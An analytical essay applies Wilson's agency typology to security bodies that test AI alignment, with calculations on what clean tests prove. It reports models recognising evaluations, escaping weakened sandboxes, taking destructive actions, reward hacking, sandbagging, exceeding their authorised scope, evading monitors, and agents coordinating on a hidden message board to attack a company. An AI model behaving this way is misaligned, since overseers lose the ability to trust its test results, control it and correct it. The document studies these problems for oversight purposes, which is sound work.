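# Wilson's Agency Types and Security Agencies That Cannot Observe AI Alignment

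## Wilson's four types of agency

Governments have begun to ask defence ministries, intelligence agencies and a few specialised testing institutes to make sure that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers or users intend even when nobody is checking. Inspectors can run tests and read logs, but they cannot observe what a system does when nobody is watching. One worry is that a security agency responsible for a result it can only partly see may fall back on the work it can see, such as running tests and signing forms, and continue long after that work has stopped giving any information about safety. The theory behind this worry comes mainly from the American political scientist James Q. Wilson, who classified government agencies by how much their managers can observe.

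Wilson, who spent most of his career at Harvard and died in 2012, published *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* in 1989. He built the book from cases and used hardly any statistics. As Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* recounts, he starts with armies, prisons and schools, and asks why organisations with similar resources perform so differently. Some American state prisons stayed orderly while similar ones elsewhere were violent. The same school got very different test scores under different principals. On Wilson's account, the German army beat the French in 1940 largely because it left tactical choices to the units doing the fighting, which could then appear where the French least expected them.

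Wilson also wanted to show why running an agency is harder than running a firm. *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, an extract from the book, lists constraints that bind public agencies much more tightly than private ones. Public agencies can't keep their earnings for the benefit of their members, and their administrators can't move staff, money and equipment around as they would like. They must also serve goals that somebody else chose, as a defence ministry must when it is ordered to make AI safe.

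### Operators, managers and executives

Wilson divides an agency's staff into operators, managers and executives. Carpenter (2020), in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, calls this division "perhaps his crowning achievement" in administrative research. Operators are the front-line staff who do the agency's defining work, such as the clerk who processes a pension claim, the patrol officer, the infantryman or the engineer who runs a test on an AI model. Managers supervise the operators and try to get them to do that work. Executives head the agency and spend much of their time on matters outside it, defending its territory and dealing with legislators, presidents and courts.

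The division matters because Wilson explains agencies from the bottom up. A junior diplomat cannot work out what to do each day from a goal like "Promote the long-range security and well-being of the United States", an example in the review of the book that the policy consultant davekasten posted on the forum LessWrong. In Wilson's cases, what operators do usually depends on the situation they face, their earlier training, their colleagues' expectations or the available technology.

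Once operators have settled into a task, they tend to treat it as the agency's purpose and resist tasks that don't fit. Wilson's best example is the Social Security Administration, the federal body that pays state pensions. Its staff had welcomed longer opening hours, including evenings and weekends, because these helped pensioners get their cheques. Then the agency also had to decide who was truly too disabled to work. As davekasten retells it, deadlines slipped, morale collapsed and quarrels with Congress never seemed to end. The Agriculture Department even tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget. This is evidence against the common idea that agencies always want to grow. It is also a reason for caution about any plan that simply gives an existing body the goal of alignment, because its operators would still have to work out what task that goal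 involves.

### Outputs and outcomes

Wilson describes the four types on pages 158 to 171 of the book, in a chapter on compliance, his word for the problem of getting operators to do what managers want. The types are based on a distinction between outputs and outcomes.

Wilson uses "output" to mean the work that an agency's staff do day to day, such as processing claims, patrolling streets or teaching lessons. An outcome is the change that this work is meant to bring about, such as a pensioner having money to live on, a street becoming safer or a child learning to read. Economists usually use "output" more narrowly, to mean a good or service that somebody receives. A diplomat's lunch with a foreign official is an output in Wilson's sense, whether or not anything comes of it.

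Wilson classifies agencies by whether managers can see what their operators are doing and whether they can see what difference that work makes. Both are matters of degree, but Wilson simplifies each to a yes or a no, which gives four types of agency.

| | Managers can see outcomes | Managers can hardly see outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see outputs** | Production agency (pension payments, tax collection, the post) | Procedural agency (workplace safety inspection, an army in peacetime) |
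| **Managers can hardly see outputs** | Craft agency (forest rangers, criminal investigators, an army at war) | Coping agency (schools, police patrols, diplomacy) |

**Production agencies** include the Internal Revenue Service, the Postal Service and the pension side of the Social Security Administration. A pension manager can count the claims a clerk handled and check that the right cheque reached the right person. Tax managers can measure how much money audits bring in, and postal managers can time a letter from one city to another. These managers control staff much as a factory manager would, by setting targets and comparing offices.

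When a number decides careers, employees usually put too much effort into it and some cheat, while work that nobody counts gets neglected. Law & Liberty cites the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers and was found to be falsifying its records to conceal long waiting times. So even in the easiest of the four types of agency, the reported figures may be false. Observability means only that a manager who looks hard can find out the truth.

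Wilson's standard example of a **procedural agency** is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces. Its managers can see how many sites an inspector visited and what violations they recorded, but can't easily see whether workers are healthier as a result. A disease caused by dust or solvents may take twenty years to appear, in someone who has since changed jobs and also smoked.

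Managers in such an agency control how people do the work. They write standard operating procedures and watch closely to see that staff follow them. Wilson argues that government managers can seldom hire trained professionals and leave them to use their judgement, even though that might seem the natural choice when nobody can tell which method gets results. A manager who can't point to good results needs some other defence when a legislator or a judge asks questions, and the defence available is that the staff followed the rules. The typical failure is that following procedure replaces the agency's purpose. The agency can do everything correctly for years without anyone, inside or outside, knowing whether it does any good.

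In **craft agencies**, managers can observe the results of the work but not the work itself. Forest rangers work alone or in small groups, far from headquarters, so nobody in Washington can watch them, but anyone can inspect the state of the forest. Wilson also includes the Army Corps of Engineers, because people can see whether a dam holds, and criminal investigators, whose supervisors don't sit in on most interviews but do learn whether a case stood up in court.

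Managers of craft agencies pick people carefully, train them in a shared professional ethos, and then judge them mostly by results. They can leave a good deal of authority in the field because the results will reveal bad local decisions. But they can't see how an operator got a result, so they can't tell a detective who closes cases by beating suspects from one who closes them lawfully. Wilson therefore treats professional standards and a strong sense of mission as the main protection against abuse in these agencies, though that protection depends on the standards staff actually hold.

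**Coping agencies.** A head teacher sees little of what happens in each classroom, and can't say how much of a pupil's progress is due to the teacher and how much to the pupil's home. A police sergeant isn't in the patrol car, and the crime rate rises and falls for reasons unrelated to patrols. Diplomats' managers face the same difficulty. Foreign service officers mostly observe and report, Law & Liberty notes, and nobody can easily trace a given officer's reports to a given result.

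Managers of coping agencies can try to recruit good people, but after that they mostly deal with complaints. *Wilson on Bureaucracy Belated Review* (2013) reproduces a passage in which Wilson says that police chiefs rarely lose their jobs because crime went up, but can easily lose them if somebody shows that an officer beat a prisoner or that the department ignored a call for help. Operators notice this and conclude that their superiors will side with whoever complains, which creates lasting distrust between operators and managers. Some managers respond by counting whatever they can, such as tickets and arrests, and so run a coping agency as if it were a production agency.

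Talented executives may bypass their organisation. Law & Liberty observes that the most effective secretaries of state, above all Henry Kissinger in Wilson's telling, often made their breakthroughs by working around the career staff. That may produce a treaty, but it doesn't help the next secretary judge which diplomats are good.

### The same army in peace and in war

Armies appear in two boxes of Wilson's grid, and the reason they do is the part of his scheme closest to the problem of AI.

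Wilson classifies the peacetime armed forces as a procedural organisation. Officers can inspect almost everything their soldiers do, including drill, the condition of vehicles, rifle range scores and how quickly a unit deploys on exercise. This work is meant to produce an army that would win a war, but only a war can show whether it does. Exercises against friendly units provide some evidence, but the people who design them share the army's assumptions about how an enemy would fight. Commanders therefore manage through regulations and inspections, which cover the work they can see.

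War makes an army's outputs harder to observe and its outcomes easier to observe. A general can't follow what each platoon does under fire, but can see whether a hill has changed hands. An army at war is therefore much closer to a craft agency. According to Law & Liberty, commanders usually loosen peacetime rules in combat and rely more on training and on the judgement of the people at the front. Even so, the same essay concedes that outsiders struggle to judge how a campaign is going from day to day, or whether its casualties are acceptable for what it gains.

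Law & Liberty lists the military only as a craft agency and omits the procedural type from its summary, which leaves out the most useful half of the example. In Wilson's fuller account, an agency's type depends on what events allow managers to see, not on its name or statute, so an event can change it overnight. This also means that an army may perfect the wrong drill for twenty years without any sign of a problem. The French army had its own doctrine and inspections between the wars, and about six weeks of fighting in 1940 showed that they were inadequate.

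### What Wilson claimed, and what he didn't

The grid sorts agencies only roughly. Many are borderline cases, and some fit more than one type. The book's index lists the Social Security Administration as both a production agency and a procedural one, which makes sense because a manager can confirm that a pension cheque arrived but can't confirm in the same way that a claimant with back pain is unable to work. The index also lists police departments as both coping and production agencies. Classifying a particular task is usually safer than classifying a whole agency.

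Wilson was also sceptical of grand theory. He wrote in the preface, as quoted by davekasten, that he had come to have "grave doubts" that anything deserving the name of organisation theory would ever exist. John DiIulio, his student and later co-author, recalls in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* that Wilson opened the book by warning that it "is not very theoretical, neither is it very practical". Wilson rejected the view that officials simply try to maximise their budgets. In his account, they respond to several influences, including the need to get through the day's workload, their peers' opinions and their own convictions. The typology therefore describes a pressure on managers, but a procedural agency need not give in to it.

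Wilson also attributed agency failures to causes other than unobservable outcomes. A second essay at Law & Liberty summarizes his explanations as a gap between front-line work and the agency's objectives, vague or conflicting goals, and many procedural demands. An agency can have all three problems even when its outcomes are observable. If an AI-testing body performs poorly, unobservable outcomes will be only one of several possible causes.

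Wilson supports his scheme with well-chosen cases, but he didn't sample agencies and check how many behaved as their type would suggest. Carpenter credits him with being more careful about comparisons within and across his categories than many of the scholars who borrowed them, and adds that some comparisons between bureaucracies are literally nonsensical. davekasten remarks that the Defense Department, the FBI and the Army Corps of Engineers, all of which Wilson admired, came to have very different reputations in the decade after the book. The cases are also overwhelmingly American. According to Law & Liberty's summary of the one chapter on other countries, British officials rely more on professional self-direction and are often better able to dismiss political challenges, so a British agency might handle a hidden outcome differently from an American one.

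DiIulio writes that Wilson loved stories of agencies that worked, but tended to regard them as lucky accidents and doubted that anyone could produce them by design.

### Alignment, and the agencies in view

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Suppose a programmer gives an AI system faulty software and a set of automatic checks, and asks it to fix the software until the checks pass. An aligned system fixes the software. A misaligned one might rewrite the checks so that the faulty software passes, or it might fix the software when it judges that somebody will look and tamper with the checks when it judges that nobody will. A system that tries to fix the software and fails lacks skill rather than alignment, and a fair test will generally expose that. A system that behaves well only under observation is harder to detect,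 because its record under observation is the same as an aligned system's. In Wilson's vocabulary, an agency's test runs and reviews of AI systems are outputs, and the outcome is that the systems in use go on doing what people intended.

Several kinds of public body now help secure that outcome. Defence ministries buy and use AI systems, and some have test offices that report on whether equipment works under realistic conditions. In the United States the main one is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress set up in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to assess their own work. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency in the United States and GCHQ in Britain also use AI, and they know things about attackers that civilian testers do not. Much of their work is secret, so most outsiders who might otherwise check it cannot.

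The newest bodies are the state AI-testing institutes. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, and Britain has the AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry. Both had "Safety" in their names until 2025, when their governments renamed them and put more emphasis on national security. Calling them security agencies stretches the term a little, since neither commands troops or runs spies. They belong with the others because they test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for dangers to national security, and because a ministry that wants to know whether a model is safe to use has few other public bodies to ask.

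## What tests can and cannot show about alignment

A single log of an AI system rewriting the checks it was supposed to pass proves that the system can cheat, but a log without cheating proves much less, since the system may still have a fault that the tests haven't triggered or may behave well only when observed. Passing an alignment test therefore means only that no failure has been found so far. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, know of no test that can positively guarantee a model's reliability. A clean record is still some evidence of alignment, and two short calculations give a rough estimate of how much.

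### Three thousand clean trials

If a testing institute runs a model through 3,000 independent trials and records no failures, the model's true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series.

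A rate of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses, and a ministry that gives a model to all its staff could reach a million uses within months. That rate is acceptable if the failures are clumsy sentences, but 3,000 trials are far too few if a single failure could leak a war plan. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

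Even the 0.1% depends on the trials being independent, which they often aren't. Willison (2025) quotes the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. One test suite gave models the chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes, using many similar variants of three core scenarios. A thousand variants of each would make 3,000 runs. But a model that handles one blackmail story well will probably handle the next one well too, so the runs would provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

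The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in a paper of 13 November 2026 that a model may behave differently in real use than in tests that send it one prompt at a time and count refusals. A model may answer properly at first and then give harmful information after a user has gradually changed the context, so three thousand clean answers to single prompts put no bound on its behavior late in a long conversation.

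### What a pass does to the odds

The other calculation shows how much a pass should reassure someone who already suspects a model. In this example, 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned. The 10% is invented, since nobody knows the true share. Aligned models pass the test 98% of the time, so 882 of the 900 pass. The result then depends on how often misaligned models pass.

| | Misaligned models pass 90% of the time | Misaligned models pass 20% of the time |
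|---|---|---|
| Aligned models that pass | 882 | 882 |
| Misaligned models that pass | 90 | 20 |
| Chance that a model which passed is misaligned | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Chance that a model which failed is misaligned | 36% | 82% |

Passing the weaker test lowers the probability that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 9.3%, which hardly justifies running the test. Passing the stronger one lowers it to about 2.2%. Both tests would produce the same certificate, so an official reading it couldn't tell which test the model had passed.

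The 2.2% depends much more on how often a misaligned model would pass than on how often an aligned one would. If the pass rate of aligned models dropped from 98% to 90%, the 2.2% would rise only to 2.4%. The pass rate of misaligned models can't be worked out from a list of passes. Estimating it requires models already known to be misaligned, as in seeded-fault tests, where somebody plants a known fault to see whether the testers find it.

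Repeating a weak test helps only if each repetition has an independent chance of catching a misaligned model. Ten independent passes on the weaker test would lower the probability of misalignment to about 4.5%. But if a misaligned model passes because it recognises the test, it will probably recognise the next nine as well, and the probability will stay close to 9.3%.

### Models that recognise tests

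Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that somebody is testing it. It first attracted attention through an anecdote, which *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recounts along with what followed. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a test that somebody might have inserted an odd sentence as a joke or to see whether it was paying attention. By 2025, Apollo Research had found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of some runs designed to reveal scheming, the concealed pursuit of goals a model's developers didn't intend.

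The problem became more obvious with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model told its evaluators it thought it was being tested, or refused to answer, about 13% of the time, far more often than earlier models. Li and colleagues cite another figure from the model's system card: the rate at which it voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. The gap between 13% and 80% suggests how much these rates depend on the choice of tests and the counting method.

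Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. Its researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and suppressed them while the model worked through its test scenarios. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Transformer notes that it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient. That matters for judging the model's character, but it doesn't make its behaviour in real use any easier to predict from tests.

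A month later Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail and murder suite for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had shown many clear signs of recognising all three scenarios, and Anthropic didn't trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real extreme situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions a third party that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model, because the model so often talked about being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

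The system cards of 2026 mostly continue the trend:

- For Claude Opus 4.6, the count of spoken awareness improved on the previous model's. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's warning that further analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it.
- For Claude Mythos Preview, researchers looked for signs of suspicion inside the model as well as in its text. hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises the result: the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite.
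- In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor on most alignment measures, and in the same summary noted "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".
- In June, Anthropic found spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 significantly higher than in earlier models, and Anthropic called the awareness of Claude Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized".
- In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

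All of these figures come from Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed results on this subject, so the figures don't show that its models are worse in this respect than anyone else's.

Counting remarks about being tested in transcripts is the easiest way to measure a model's awareness of it, but probably a poor one. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. They recorded how a model's internal activity differed between the prompts in 16 pairs, where one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used these differences to build a simple detector, then checked whether it could separate real conversations from benchmark questions. Its score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen benchmark question as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect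 sorting gives 1. The detector scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs contained no sign of awareness.

The detector's score for a prompt also did little to predict whether the model's answer would mention a test, and for most of the models it did no better than a random direction in the model's internal activity. Models may often detect a test without mentioning it, or the detector may have been partly picking up something else, such as the difference in style between chat and benchmark questions. Heidari and colleagues have some evidence for the first explanation, because pushing a model's activity towards the "test" side made its answers mention being tested more often. But 0.7 is a modest score, it comes from the best layer in each case, and the models are much smaller than frontier models.

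Li and colleagues, from LASR Labs, the University of Pennsylvania and the UK AI Security Institute, directly measured how well 12 models, including several frontier ones, could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to classify them. One question was whether a subtly wrong answer would make anyone suffer in the real world. Because different wordings worked for different models, they chose up to five questions for each model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

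Those scores measure what a model can do when asked, so they are closer to an upper limit on what it notices unprompted. That reading assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The researchers also found a bias that earlier work had missed, in which every model they used as a judge tended to classify transcripts written by Claude models as real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, so a careless choice of transcripts could change which model looked most aware.

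Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability (2026)* found that detection and behaviour can diverge substantially in open models. But *Xeno-Interpretability (2026)* cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse if it thinks a scenario is a simulation, because it expects no consequences. A tester who knows that a model recognised the test therefore doesn't know whether the model would behave better or worse outside it.

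### How awareness changes the two calculations

Suppose the model recognised 29% of the 3,000 clean trials as tests, the rate that researchers found inside Mythos Preview. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, those 870 trials carry no information about real use. The other 2,130 give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.14%, or 1,400 failures in a million uses, so the loss of information is tolerable. If the model recognised 90% of the trials, only 300 would count and the bound would rise to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million. If it recognised all of them, the tests would give no bound.

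In the calculation with 1,000 models, awareness of being tested raises the pass rate of the misaligned ones. They pass the stronger test 20% of the time when they don't recognise it, and are assumed to always pass when they do. If they recognise it 29% of the time, their pass rate rises to 43%, and the probability that a model that has passed is misaligned rises from 2.2% to 4.7%. If they recognise it 90% of the time, that probability is 9.4%, and the stronger test is as uninformative as the weaker one. A misaligned model that behaved perfectly in every test would pass more often than an honest model that occasionally slips, so a pass would make misalignment very slightly more likely.

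These simple cases assume that recognising a test always produces good behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment suggests that the real effect was smaller for that model. But the share of tests that a model recognises is also uncertain. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, said models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates Opus 4.8's awareness of tests. It adds that the AI systems judging the results came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

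The Mythos 5.2 results illustrate this difficulty. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 is also one of the two models that voiced the most suspicion of being tested. Anthropic says this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

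Part of the improvement is probably genuine. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion of being tested less often than Mythos 5.2 and still had a rate of only 3.3%, which is hard to explain if suspicion alone keeps the rates low. But models also recognise tests without saying so, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Nobody yet knows how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to real use.

### Seth and Sankarapu's case against behavioural assurance

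In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argued that governments want behavioural tests to verify safety claims that such tests can't verify. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability or treats two groups of applicants differently, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because it could conceal one during testing. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't check it reproducibly or if the evidence doesn't support it.

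To show how common the problem is, the paper examines 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and company safety frameworks. For each, it compares the access to a model that the accepted evidence assumes with the access outside testers can normally get. Access ranges from questioning the model, to reading its documentation, to inspecting its internal workings. The paper codes an instrument Green if testers already have enough access, Amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and Red if testers would need access that nobody provides at scale.

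Sixteen of the 21 were rated Amber, and three, including California's SB-53, a law requiring frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks, were rated Red. Only Singapore's scheme, built around a testing toolkit called AI Verify, was partly Green, because most of its claims concern things that tests can measure. A United Nations resolution received no colour.

The coding is the weakest part of the paper. Eight of the Amber instruments require only behavioural access, which outside testers already have, so they should be Green by the paper's own definition. SB-53 is Red although its listed evidence consists of behavioural tests and documents. In its worked explanation, the paper assumes that the law expects developers to be able to rule out hidden objectives, then judges that tests and documents can't do this. So the colours mostly reflect a view about what can be proved rather than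 what access is available.

There are smaller problems too. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They refer to four Red rows, but their table has three, apparently because they counted SB-1047, a vetoed Californian bill, twice. It is also debatable whether the title correctly describes what the laws require, since Seth and Sankarapu concede that many of the instruments deliberately require a documented process because proof is unattainable.

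Their basic argument doesn't depend on the table, however. It describes the extreme case of the calculation above, in which misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones, so a pass doesn't change the probability of misalignment. The argument is weaker when models hide their misalignment imperfectly. A test that catches 80% of misaligned models doesn't verify that a model that passes is aligned, but a pass cuts the probability of misalignment by more than three-quarters, and governments approve many things on weaker evidence. To rely on that reduction, however, the testers would have to know that the test catches 80% of misaligned models.

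The paper anticipates the objection that aviation regulators also work with probabilities, and that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, can be built on them. It replies that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Neither is yet true of frontier AI.

Seth and Sankarapu want testers to examine models' internal workings as well, and cite research in which internal detectors caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. They concede most to the objection that internal evidence may turn out to be just as fragile. If it does, they recommend that governments narrow the claims they ask for. Another objection is that developers could limit what a model can do, whatever its goals. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this is useful but say it answers a different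 question, because limiting a model doesn't show whether it is honest.

They also name results that would change their minds. One is evaluators routinely catching hidden-objective failures before release without looking inside the model.

### Misbehaviour that people did see

The events of 2026 don't quite meet that condition, but they show that much misbehaviour is visible. Mythos 5 broke out of its weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios even though it often recognised tests. According to its system card, it also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity indicated that it was aware of overstepping at the time.

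Outside testers also find large differences between models. The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan's December 2026 results over 25 scenarios, with rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 0.8% is harder to interpret than the 62.8%, because it could reflect a model that cheats less or one that cheats less when it is being tested.

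Test results sometimes change decisions. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. This is probably the best evidence that testing hasn't become a formality, since a company gave up a commercial launch over the results. But the fault was of a kind that tests can catch much more easily, because the model plainly exceeded its instructions during testing rather than only in real use.

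The Hugging Face breach brought misbehaviour to light in another way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while working on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent testing organisation, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In METR's view, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Business Standard likewise reports that the models became focused on solving the evaluation.

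These agents had every reason to know that they were in a test, but they misbehaved anyway, on a scale that left an enormous record. The victim disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. The messages existed the whole time, but evidently nobody with the authority to stop the agents had read and understood them soon enough.

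### Before deployment, after an incident, or not at all

Before deployment, testers can see what a model is able to do if it tries. They can also see misbehaviour that is frequent and doesn't depend on whether the model believes the situation is real. In 3,000 realistic trials, a fault that occurs once in 100 uses is practically certain to appear, and one that occurs once in 1,000 uses has about a 95% chance of appearing. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has only a 26% chance, and would still cause about 100 failures in a million uses. The sandbox escapes and the overreach of GPT-6.1 Astra were common enough to find.

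**After an incident**, people can find rarer faults and faults that arise only in conditions the testers didn't think of, if somebody notices the damage and can trace it to a model. Developers can therefore learn things from incidents that they had not learned from tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, said that the company had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described "increased uncertainty" after incident disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. In November, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low rather than very low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with that rating but describes such judgements as ultimately "a function of vibes".

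Monitoring can provide some of this evidence earlier. Business Standard reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. But Anthropic's Risk Report warns that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers think, in which case monitoring has some of the same weakness as testing.

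Some misbehaviour can go entirely unnoticed because it has no obvious victim. Anthropic's report discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The resulting low score looks the same as one caused by a lack of ability. Misbehaviour can also go unnoticed in everyday work. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to summarise 400 diplomatic cables, and the model leaves out the one that matters. The summary reads well and nothing breaks. To discover the omission, the analyst would have to read all 400 cables, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

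## Which type of agency alignment work creates

A ministry that wants its AI systems to be aligned has to test a model before release, approve it for use, have staff use it, and find out what happened if it goes wrong. Managers can see much more of some of these jobs than of others, so each job has to be classified separately in Wilson's grid.

| Task | What a manager can see of the work | What anyone can see of the result | Type |
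|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Nearly all of it: the tests, transcripts and scores | Dangerous abilities and frequent faults, but not how the model will behave in use | Procedural |
| Approving a model for use | The decision, but little of the reasoning | Some wrong approvals, after an incident; almost no wrong refusals | Coping, or procedural once the rules require a file |
| Operating it in the field | Full logs, which staff mostly don't read | A great deal in some uses, almost nothing in others | Mostly coping, but craft or production where results soon show |
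| Investigating incidents | Little until the investigators report | Whether the explanation holds up, if engineers can reproduce the fault | Craft |

**Testing** is the most visible of these jobs. A manager can check which tests an engineer ran, how often and on which version of the model, and can ask a colleague to rerun them. If the aim is to learn whether a model can write working malware, the manager can also check the result, since anyone can try the malware. This part of the job is close to production work. But the manager still can't see whether the model will behave well in use.

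Some testing is also harder to supervise than the table suggests. Red-teamers improvise attacks on a model to provoke bad behaviour, and if they find nothing for a week, the model may be robust or the testers may be unimaginative. A manager who reads every transcript still can't see the attacks that better testers would have thought of. Red-teaming is therefore closer to a coping task than fixed tests are.

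When an official approves a model, the manager sees a decision and perhaps a short note. If the model then leaks a secret, people may hear about it. If the official turns down a model that would have behaved perfectly, nobody finds out, because the ministry never uses it. Critics can therefore blame the official for wrongly approving a model, but hardly ever for wrongly refusing one. *How Security Agencies Control Change* (Roberts 2009), a study of the FBI and the CIA, cites research showing that reducing one of these errors may increase the other. An official who wants to avoid blame has a reason to refuse too many models, or to approve them in a way that shifts the blame elsewhere.

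**Operating** a model can leave a record that police sergeants never had of patrols, because computers can log every prompt, answer and command. That record should make the work easy to supervise, but only if somebody reads it. If a ministry's staff hold 10,000 conversations with a model in a day and each takes five minutes to review, reading them all would take about 104 reviewers working eight hours without a break. Hiring them would make the work procedural. Most ministries would probably read a sample or use another model to review the conversations, in which case they would also need to know whether the second model is aligned.

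Secrecy makes supervision even harder. In *Implementing Change*, a chapter on reforming American intelligence analysis, Zegart describes how specialised units struggle to understand one another's work. Intelligence agencies also keep information in compartments, so the person who understands the model may not have clearance to see what it is doing.

Whether an agency can observe the result of using a model depends on the job. An army that plans supply routes with one will soon know whether the fuel arrived, so the planning is close to craft work. If the model fills in pension claims and a clerk checks each payment, the ministry has a production task. An analyst who relies on a model's summary of diplomatic cables gets no such feedback, and neither does the analyst's manager.

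**Investigating** an incident is the job whose results are easiest to observe, provided that somebody noticed the incident. Investigators may spend weeks on logs and interviews that their supervisor never sees. But if they conclude that a particular instruction caused an agent to attack another company, engineers can test this conclusion by running the agent with and without that instruction. Wilson classed criminal investigators as craft workers for much the same reason. Motives are harder to establish than causes. Even with the agents' own messages from the Hugging Face breach, METR reported only what the agents seemed to be trying to do.

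### From a judgement to a file

An agency whose outcomes are hidden is procedural if managers can see the work and coping if they can't. A rule about paperwork can move a task from one type to the other.

Suppose a defence ministry asks an experienced engineer whether a model is safe enough to plan convoys. She questions the developer, tries the model for a week and says yes. This is a coping task, because her manager can't see how good her judgement was and may never find out from the outcome. Then the ministry starts to require a 40-page risk assessment with a signature under each of 12 headings. Her manager can now count the assessments, notice blank headings and send back late ones. The task has become procedural, because the ministry has created an output it can inspect, although the outcome is still as hidden as before.

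The assessment may still be useful. Its twelve headings could lead the engineer to check a danger she would otherwise have skipped, and if a convoy goes astray, an investigator can use it to find out what she knew. But the manager sees only that she filled in each heading, which a careless engineer could also do.

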